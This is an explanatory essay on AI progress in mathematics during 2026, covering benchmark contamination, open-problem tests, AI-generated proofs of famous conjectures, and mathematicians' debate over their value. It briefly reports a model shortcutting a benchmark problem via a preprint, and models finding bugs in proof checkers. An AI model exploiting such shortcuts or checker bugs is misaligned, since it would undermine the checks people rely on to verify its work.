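OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems and solutions, which could inflate its models' scores. Epoch AI keeps a portion back, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares results on the two groups. In the first three tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems OpenAI could see in full and 42% of those held back. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so there is no clear sign that OpenAI's access inflated the score, though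 samples this small could hide a moderate effect.

The same analysis describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro appeared to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author did not know the preprint existed. Finding a relevant result in the literature is a valuable research skill, but the problem was supposed to measure something else.

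### What a full score leaves out

Every FrontierMath problem had an answer that its author already knew. This made automatic marking possible, but it also meant that a perfect score showed only that a model had matched the authors' answers. A model that found a deeper reason for an answer or a much more general theorem would still earn one point. A model could show that it knew better than an author only by contradicting the official answer, and its response would be marked wrong until somebody corrected that answer.

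Many other tests have the same limit. Greg Burnham wrote in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) that the usual kind of reasoning test had become obsolete. Such tests use written tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can complete in a few hours. He suggested dropping at least one of these features. Dropping the requirement that experts can do the tasks leads to tests made of unsolved problems.

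### Tests made of open problems

Some unsolved problems can be marked without a known answer because their solutions are much easier to check than to find. One problem in Epoch AI's collection of open problems was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a grid of 668 rows and 668 columns in which every entry is 1 or −1 and any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill in the grid, far too many to search. A computer can check a proposed solution almost instantly by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows.

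Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement introduced a pilot version of the FrontierMath: Open Problems collection in January 2026. By the end of July it contained 50 problems, each with a program to check solutions. Mathematicians proposed the problems, and an editorial board sorted them into four levels of importance. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* page defines a "moderately interesting" problem, the lowest level, as one at least ten years old that at least two independent teams have worked on. A solution to a problem at the highest level would interest a typical mathematician in any field and could rank among the year's best results.

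The collection was meant to put the individual successes of 2026 in context. A few solutions show that AI can solve some open problems, but not how many comparable problems it tried and failed to solve. With a list drawn up in advance, researchers can measure the share that AI solves. Epoch AI also hopes the collection will help it notice if an AI system solves a problem by inventing new theory rather than applying known techniques, although nobody can tell beforehand which problems require new theory.

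The need for automatic checking excludes a large part of mathematics. A program can confirm that a grid is a Hadamard matrix, but if no such grid existed, there would be nothing to submit. The problems therefore mostly ask for particular objects or algorithms, and many come from combinatorics and number theory. Epoch AI acknowledges that very many important questions cannot be included, and that AI may be unusually good at the kind that can. Some checking programs accept strong numerical evidence instead of proof. For example, a submitted program that quickly factors very large numbers almost certainly relies on a new discovery, even if nobody has proved that it always works.

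Nobody knows the highest possible score, either. Epoch AI estimates that at least 10% of the problems, and probably less than 40%, have no solution that its programs could accept, because the object a problem asks for may not exist or may be too large to check. Epoch AI also retires each problem once it is solved, because later models could learn the published answer. The remaining problems are likely to be harder on average, so the share a new model solves cannot fairly be compared with an older model's share. For this reason, Epoch AI does not report percentage scores.

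Choosing the problems takes judgement too. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester and a member of the editorial board, expects every mathematician to find some of the choices baffling, because tastes differ widely. By September 2026, Epoch AI had removed one problem because a solution would not be worth publishing and another because it was not notable enough after all. It had removed two more because their checking programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions, and a fifth because it was no longer confident that the required counterexample would be small enough to check.

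Even when a solution is correct, it can be unclear who found it. In August 2026 a team solved an algebra problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, with substantial help from AI. One of the mathematicians said it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human reasoning and the AI's. Epoch AI recorded the problem as solved by humans, because its rules then credited AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. The next day it provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which a team of three people and Claude had found. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that AI had not solved alone but that people would probably not have solved without it.

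A second test avoids several of these difficulties by using Lean. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 conjectures selected from 652 open problems on Bloom's website of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Bloom chose them for their interest and difficulty, and included only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. An AI system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean without human help. This format allows questions about whether something exists at all. Every system gets the same problems and the same budget of $300 for each.

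OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. In September 2026 the same model had the highest overall score on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. By then the best systems were close to the maximum score on FrontierMath, but they had solved few of the problems in a test of unsolved mathematics. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

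A score of 3% doesn't measure the most AI can do, because a company willing to spend thousands of dollars per conjecture might solve more. A system also fails if it finds a correct argument but cannot express it in Lean, which is one reason Epoch AI had decided against using Lean for its other collection. No one knows whether a score of 100% is possible, because some of the 68 conjectures may be independent of Lean's axioms.

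## What do the open problems AI solved in 2026 show?

GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's test with a small, fixed budget. AI companies achieved far more in 2026 when they chose their own problems, used unreleased models and sometimes spent millions of dollars. By the end of November, their models had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and had settled hundreds of less famous questions. The axioms did not change in the meantime, so a good enough reasoner could have found these answers earlier. The results therefore give some idea of how much room for improvement the best mathematicians had left.

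### From one Erdős problem to ten results for $2,000

In January GPT-5.2 Pro and the AI prover Aristotle solved problem 728 on Bloom's website. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote an informal argument, and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously. Nobody could find an earlier solution in the literature. This was worth checking because one company had previously announced ten solved Erdős problems whose answers were already published.

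Wrong proofs were a bigger nuisance. Google DeepMind tried a model on a large number of Erdős problems and found that only 6.5% of 200 graded solutions were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). A mathematician would have had to read about fifteen of them, on average, to find a good one.

In May, George Tsoukalas and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this problem with a system that, like AlphaProof, uses Lean to check every step. According to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026), the system solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. It did best in areas where Lean's library already had many of the necessary definitions and lemmas.

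AI soon settled better-known conjectures. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture that among n points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than n. By the end of July, Claude had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, described as a century-old problem. The conjecture was that if polynomial formulas turn one set of coordinates into another, and a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then polynomial formulas can also reverse the change. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than fifty years, as Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports. The conjecture states that in any network that stays connected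 when a single link fails, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice.

At the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to problems on which the main result had not improved for at least a decade. OpenAI said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. At about $200 each, the solutions could not have needed much computation by 2026 standards. Some of the problems may have stayed open because few people were working on them.

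### An attempt on the Riemann hypothesis fails in August

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s with real part above 1, and it has a standard extension to other values of s. Apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that all of these have real part exactly 1/2, so they lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread.

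In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and over a day and a half it coordinated about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the main ideas, 13 contributed suggestions, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and the remaining two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent encouragement such as "keep going".

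Claude raised the proven share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, though it did not prove the Riemann hypothesis. Hugh Montgomery had shown in 1973 that if the hypothesis is true, at least two-thirds of the zeros are simple. (A zero is simple if the function behaves near it like x near 0, rather than like x².) Claude's *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function* proves, without assuming the hypothesis, that at least two-thirds of the zeros are simple and lie on the critical line.

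The central step uses an elementary inequality. If r nonzero numbers have sum s and their squares have sum q, then r is at least s²/q. With s = 10 and q = 5, for instance, there must be at least 20 numbers. Knowing the two sums is therefore enough to prove that there are many numbers, without finding any of them. Claude applied an inequality like this to an expression built from the zeros, in which zeros on the line and zeros off it contribute with opposite signs. The sums came from methods that number theorists already had. Claude's contribution was to handle both kinds of zero together by combining a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri.

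Copies of Claude reviewed the proof, searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it, and proved the result again from scratch. Two mathematicians at Anthropic then studied the proof, and Claude worked with another employee on a Lean version. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, the word fragments that language models generate.

Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American wrote at the time that most serious mathematicians would never try to make progress on it.

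### Navier–Stokes takes 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the velocity at each point, p the pressure, ν the viscosity and f any outside force. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the fluid is never compressed. Viscosity tends to smooth the motion out, and nobody knew whether a smooth flow could nevertheless reach infinite speed in a finite time.

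The Clay Institute offered a million-dollar prize for a proof of any one of four statements about fluid flow. In statements A and B, a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in a repeating pattern (B). In C and D, a smooth flow can break down under a smooth outside force in the same two settings. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, although its total energy stays finite. Several terms in the Navier–Stokes equation become enormous but almost cancel, so the outside force stays smooth.

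OpenAI heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and on 1 September it put groups of AI agents to work on every open problem on the institute's list and on a few easier ones. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a breakdown in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also had another AI system pass useful findings between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced the proof 88 hours after the start.

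The Navier–Stokes effort used about 130 billion output tokens, more than 4,000 times as many as Claude's work on the zeta function. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated the cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

A model took another 17 hours to produce and check a Lean proof that the breakdown occurs. However, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an October analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader who uses the written proof to understand why the theorem is true may therefore be following an argument that no machine has checked.

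The prize problem is settled, but the proof does not determine whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof that it can, which they developed with AI. Torres reports that Terence Tao classed this second proof as readable but incomplete.

### Four thousand problems at once

OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, was less selective. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and published 722 papers, organised into 372 groups. Dent (2026) writes in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computation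 as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer examined the release four days later in *On mass-produced math* (2026). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues considered normal for mathematics at this level. Most of the results were proofs about infinitely many cases and only 78 were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than finding odd objects that break a conjecture.

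Leech and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failed attempts cost about the same, all 4,000 together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, which is comparable to the cost of Navier–Stokes alone.

One result concerned whether a program can decide, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no program can do this for solutions in whole numbers, but nobody had settled the question for fractions. The obvious approach was to extend the earlier theorem by finding a suitable formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find one. OpenAI's 62-page proof does not need such a formula, and relies on two other new results from the same release.

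The release also included a proof of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which took longer than the standard three hours. OpenAI's model proved that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the critical line, so none of them has a real part below 1/8 either. Previously, mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a thin region along each edge of the critical strip, and the width of that region shrinks towards zero with height. The theorem also limits the error in the standard estimate for the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10^16 that is about 10^14, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would give roughly 10^8.

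The mathematician Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving the quasi-Riemann hypothesis without proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Human experts then worked through the proof. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) contrasts it with other recent AI proofs.

Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture limits how small a region can be if a needle fits inside it in every direction, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. The model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version was ready the next day. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) lists the Kakeya and local smoothing results in the same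 collection as OpenAI's later work on matrices.

### The Riemann hypothesis falls in November

On 20 November, just over three months after Anthropic described Claude's failed attempt, Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It extends the original claim about zeta to a family of related functions. These functions describe, for example, how many primes end in 7. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had considered the problem a lifelong goal. OpenAI had used single prompts, but Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts in which Alpöge's expertise played a major role, until Claude overtook him near the end.

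The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogue of the hypothesis. The analogue limits how many solutions an equation can have in a finite number system. Stepanov's method builds a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution, just as x³ has a zero repeated three times at x = 0. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most D/m solutions, which is a strong limit when m is large.

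Repeated zeros are defined using derivatives, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge and Claude instead used chains of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift in a chain has some of the effect of an extra repetition. Alpöge found the situation in which this could work, and Claude suggested using chains of about √X lifts to study the primes up to X.

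The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Claude generated a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge did not publish. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) It certified that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that the code proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. The last point required several independently written checkers, because AI models had become good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026 (Breitner, *Riemann con leche*, 2026), and a bug in one checker is unlikely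 to be in all the others. Breitner had just finished one of the checkers, which comes with a formal proof of its own correctness.

The proof shows that mathematicians had been far from doing as well as possible on their most famous question. Chaitin had proposed adopting the Riemann hypothesis as a new axiom, but it could have been proved all along from rules that Lean users already accepted. Progress was also strikingly fast. Between August and November, the known results went from two-thirds of the zeros on the line, to no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip, to all zeros on the line. August's theorem is now mostly of historical interest, because Montgomery's 1973 argument gives the same share of simple zeros once the hypothesis is known. The hypothesis does not determine whether every zero is simple.

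It is harder to say how much of the progress came from more capable models. A non-mathematician offered encouragement during Claude's August attempt, while an expert who had prepared for the problem since he was a student guided the November proof. The October result came between the two, so the November proof also had new theorems to build on. The models improved over the same three months.

### A proof that leaves a sharper question

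Three days later, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of polynomials, called VP and VNP, are different. The question is about two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid, the permanent and the determinant. To compute the permanent, you multiply together one entry from each row, with no two in the same column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same except that half of the products are subtracted. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc.

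A grid with n rows has 1 × 2 × … × n such products, too many to add up one by one when n is large. The minus signs make a shortcut possible for the determinant, which a computer can find in roughly n³ steps. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut. He considered algebraic circuits, which are sequences of additions and multiplications that can reuse earlier results, and conjectured that the number of steps they need to compute the permanent eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

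Claude proved that any such circuit needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some fixed positive number c. For more than forty years, nobody had proved a lower bound for the permanent above about n² log n. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with an exponent of 5/4 instead of 4/3. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) puts the gap between the two at under four hours. Claude's proof came with about 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's with 440,000.

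The proof has two cases. One depends on the rank of certain matrices, and the other uses diagonalisation, which Turing also used for the halting problem. Lance Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, although a long-running research programme had tried that approach.

The new lower bound answers Valiant's yes-or-no question but grows slowly. If c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, the bound equals n³ when n is 2^27, about 134 million, and reaches n^10 only when n is 2^1000. For n = 2^27, the best known method would take about 2^134,000,000 steps. The true number could be anywhere between n³ and that figure, so how large it is remains an open question. A better reasoner might find a much faster circuit, prove a much stronger lower bound, or do some of both.

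### Questions that no one can improve on

Some of November's results left no such room. The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples, so computing them directly takes about N² operations. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a method that takes about N log N, and engineers have relied on it ever since. Nobody knew whether the log N factor was necessary.

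On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the minimum number of operations is about N√(log N). Maier explains in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026) that the result applies to linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two values already available. The lower and upper bounds match except for factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of log N. For 65,536 samples, ignoring constant factors, the direct method takes about 4.3 billion operations, Cooley and Tukey's method takes about a million, and the optimal method takes about 262,000. The proof has a Lean version, which one outsider has rebuilt and rechecked.

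No reasoner, however capable, can do substantially better than this in linear circuits, so the question of how fast the number of operations must grow in this model is settled. It may still be possible to lower the constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice, or to use operations that linear circuits do not allow.

OpenAI settled a similar question about multiplying matrices on the same day. The school method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps, and any method needs at least about n² because it has to read all the entries. Volker Strassen first improved on n³ in the late 1960s. On 6 October OpenAI published a method whose step count grows roughly as n^(9/4). For n = 10,000, ignoring constants again, n³ is a trillion and n^(9/4) is a billion. On 24 November OpenAI proved that no method can have a smaller exponent.

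In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the lower bound surprised him more than the exact value did. He had not expected proving any lower bound above 2 on the exponent to be much easier than settling P versus NP. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the exponent was 2, so they overestimated how much room for improvement there was.

Most computer scientists had made the opposite mistake about 3SAT, where much more improvement was possible than they thought. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether n yes-or-no choices can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method takes at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this in the autumn, so for any δ above zero, however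 small, there is a method that needs fewer than 2^(δn) steps. Expert opinion was therefore a poor guide to how much improvement was possible, with errors in both directions, and only proofs showed where the limits were.

A faster method can also settle a question by itself if the limit on speed is already known. The minimum spanning tree problem is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Any method has to look at all the links, so the time must grow at least in proportion to their number. In November Khanna, Putterman and Song published a method that matches this limit without making random choices. The previous best method of this kind was very slightly slower. They credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

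### How many attempts failed?

Some of the projects counted the problems they tried:

| Project | Problems tried | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind, number sequences, May | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI, ten results, August (rumoured) | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| Adamczewski and Bloom's test, GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI, October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

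The August figure is only a rumour that theHigherGeometer passed on from unnamed insiders. October's 9% includes partial solutions. OpenAI described about 6% of the problems as fully solved.

The projects used different models, budgets and lists of problems, so the percentages do not show a trend. A company's success rate also depends on how hard its chosen problems are. In every case, more than nine in ten attempts failed, even in the month with the most spectacular successes. The unsolved problems may still be within AI's reach, since most of the October problems got only one agent and one prompt, and Claude's first 650 ideas for the Riemann hypothesis also failed.

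The effort on the Clay Institute's other problems is even harder to interpret, because OpenAI moved agents away from them after a few days when Navier–Stokes looked more promising. The lack of other announced solutions that month therefore reflects both how OpenAI divided its computing power and how hard the problems were. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders cannot tell how much help the model received on the rest.

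Nobody has comparable figures for people, because mathematicians rarely publish failed attempts. No one knows, for example, how many thousands of hours they spent on the Riemann hypothesis before 2026. An AI success rate of 9% could be much better or much worse than that of a good mathematician who spent a few days on each problem.

### How much came from earlier human work?

Several of the largest results completed work that people had nearly finished. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found a way to make a fluid break down by combining infinitely many layers of smooth motion. By 2023 they had done this for the Euler equations, but with an outside force that was not smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI and the team of Buckmaster and Alpöge both relied heavily on this strategy. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and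 Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) likewise describes the paper as the output of mathematicians and AI models working together.

Claude's August result combined two existing lines of research. The quasi-Riemann proof, by its own description, makes two known methods of comparison compatible. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the November proof contains basically all the number theory of the last fifty years.

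This suggests that the literature held many combinations of ideas that nobody had tried. A person can master only a few areas, while a model has been trained on work from all of them and can test thousands of combinations. If so, some of AI's progress in 2026 came from the size of the literature, and progress might slow once models have tried the most promising combinations. The VP ≠ VNP result fits this explanation less well, because Claude bypassed the programme that mathematicians had built for the problem, although it did use a variant of an existing theory of Strassen's.

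No experiment can show what the models would have achieved without the earlier work. Human mathematicians depend on their predecessors in the same way, so relying on earlier work does not make the results less impressive, but it does make them weaker evidence of how far an AI system could go by itself from the axioms.

### What is still open?

AI still struggles with some questions that are easy to state. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank measures how many independent solutions in fractions it has. Most curves have rank 0 or 1. In mid-November, Quanta Magazine wrote that the race to find curves of high rank demonstrates AI's current limits.

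P versus NP, the question Gödel anticipated about finding short proofs, was also still open on 24 November. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP but does not settle it, because ordinary computers can do things that algebraic circuits cannot. Fortnow gives an example of the difference. Trying random numbers is a fast and almost always correct way to test whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero, but nobody knows a fast way to test whether an ordinary logical circuit always gives "false", even for a very simple type of circuit.

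Fortnow concluded that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine". Aaronson was less sure, and would not rule out a proof within weeks. He put the probability that P and NP are different at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% because the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it to 96% because VP ≠ VNP was proved.

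## Is there an endless supply of theorems worth proving?

Almost all theorems are too dull to interest anyone. For example, the identity (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 gives a different theorem of Peano arithmetic for every whole number n, but someone who knows the identity learns nothing from them. Setting n to 1 gives 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, and setting it to 1,000 gives 1,001² = 1,000,000 + 2,000 + 1.

A simpler trick produces far more theorems. For any sentence A, "1 + 1 = 2 or A" is a theorem, because 1 + 1 = 2 is. For example, "1 + 1 = 2 or the Riemann hypothesis is true" can be proved without settling the Riemann hypothesis. In PA's notation, the new theorem is twelve symbols longer than A, counting "or" as one symbol and adding a pair of brackets. So for every sentence of n symbols, true or false, there is a worthless theorem of n + 12 symbols.

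A proof checker accepts these statements just as it accepts Euclid's theorem about primes. The axioms determine which theorems follow from them, but don't rank those theorems by importance. An endless supply of theorems therefore doesn't guarantee that endlessly many are worth proving. Whether they are depends on what makes a theorem worth proving, which mathematicians disagreed about long before AI could prove theorems.

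### Choosing among theorems

In *Science and Method* (1908), the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described mathematical invention as choosing among new combinations of known facts. Anyone can make such combinations, and most are useless. He thought the facts worth studying are those that lead to a general law, as the identity above covers all its instances. He most valued facts that reveal a connection between subjects people had thought unrelated.

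By this standard, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was well worth proving. OpenAI's proof used techniques from number theorists including Alexander Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł. Dunn told Quanta Magazine that the proof was "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full Riemann hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

But counting a theorem's consequences would not measure its importance. "1 + 1 = 2" has infinitely many, including all the "or" statements above. The consequences of the Riemann hypothesis matter because number theorists already wanted them, so someone still has to judge which consequences are worth having.

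John von Neumann wrote in "The Mathematician" (1947) that most mathematical ideas begin with problems about the physical world, and that mathematicians then develop them by largely aesthetic standards. He warned that a field that has moved far from these physical problems may follow the line of least resistance and split into many insignificant branches. He allowed that people with exceptionally good taste might prevent this, but the only remedy he saw was to bring in new ideas from experience.

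If von Neumann was right, axioms alone cannot keep mathematics interesting, and mathematicians must keep drawing problems from outside the field. Number theory is hard to reconcile with this view, since it flourished for centuries with few uses outside mathematics. But he did identify a way a subject could produce new theorems forever and still run out of worthwhile ones.

### Lagrange's mine

Archimedes wrote to Eratosthenes that he expected later mathematicians to add to his theorems. The passage moved the mathematician Steven Strogatz when he discussed it with Thompson (2026), in *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep*. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, a leading eighteenth-century mathematician, was less hopeful. In September 1781 he wrote to Jean d'Alembert that mathematics was like a mine that was already very deep, and that mathematicians would have to abandon it sooner or later unless they found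 new veins. He thought physics and chemistry offered richer and easier work, and that professorships of mathematics might one day become as marginal as those of Arabic then were.

Mathematicians did find new areas of research in the nineteenth century. Carl Friedrich Gauss reorganised number theory in 1801, and within a few decades others had developed non-Euclidean geometry and the theory of functions of complex numbers. Georg Cantor began the study of infinite sets in the 1870s. The philosopher Howard Stein described the century as "a second birth of the subject" (quoted in Avigad, 2026, *The Future of Mathematics*).

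Lagrange himself had started one of the new lines of research. Around 1770 he studied what happens to certain expressions when one rearranges the solutions of an equation. Niels Henrik Abel and Évariste Galois built on this work half a century later, and it grew into group theory, now a central part of algebra. So even a first-rate mathematician could not tell how much his own discovery would lead to. This makes any forecast that mathematics will be exhausted hard to trust, but one failed forecast is weak evidence that it never will be.

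Individual branches of mathematics do run out of theorems worth proving, at least for a time. Many nineteenth-century mathematicians calculated invariants, which are expressions in a polynomial's coefficients that stay the same under suitable changes of coordinates. For ax² + bxy + cy², one invariant is b² − 4ac. The main question was whether a finite list of basic invariants always generates the rest. In 1890 David Hilbert proved that it does, without calculating the lists, and interest in the calculations soon faded. The subject revived in the 1960s, when David Mumford needed invariants to classify geometric objects. There had always been more theorems to prove about invariants, but Mumford's questions gave people a new reason to want them.

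After OpenAI released its hundreds of papers in October 2026, Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, said, "They have annihilated my field of research." Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, had warned in September that companies are using up good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Tao added that even a rumour of progress can now set off a huge AI effort, which gives mathematicians a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves.

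Lagrange feared that the remaining mathematics was too deep to reach, whereas Tao is concerned that AI companies are solving good open problems faster than anyone can find new ones. Good problems take time to find because someone has to understand a subject well enough to see what is missing from it. Tao's argument is about problems that people have already stated, so it is compatible with an unlimited supply of good problems that nobody has thought of yet.

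Forecasts about the known problems have not been reliable either. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that Tao called the quasi-Riemann result the biggest advance on its subject in fifty years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of it by 20 November.

### Proof as a stand-in for understanding

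On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration titled "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". A week later it had more than 7,000 signatures, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medallists accepted that AI can solve important open problems. They objected to companies treating those problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

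A Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), sets out the medallists' reasoning. A mathematician who solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, so the solution was good evidence that understanding had grown. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it, which sometimes took decades. When AI companies rush to announce solutions, nobody has yet extracted the new methods or properly credited earlier work. The medallists also thought that new ideas from AI would not come alive unless mathematicians developed them further.

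Attempting a problem can teach something even when the attempt fails. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, recalls trying to prove Fermat's last theorem at about the age of 11. He started with the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. Their differences are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences of those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of n-th powers always leads to a constant, 1 × 2 × … × n. This did nothing for Fermat's last theorem, but it gave him a much better grasp of difference sequences when they came up later in his education. If a machine had simply told him the theorem was true, he would have had no reason to explore these differences.

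In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof a mathematician can follow gives a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since the reader can in principle go through every step. Ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, and mathematicians have usually justified their trust in them by saying that somebody could expand them into complete formal proofs. Now that AI produces formal proofs in bulk, De Toffoli and Duede think mathematicians may want a different ideal that requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable.

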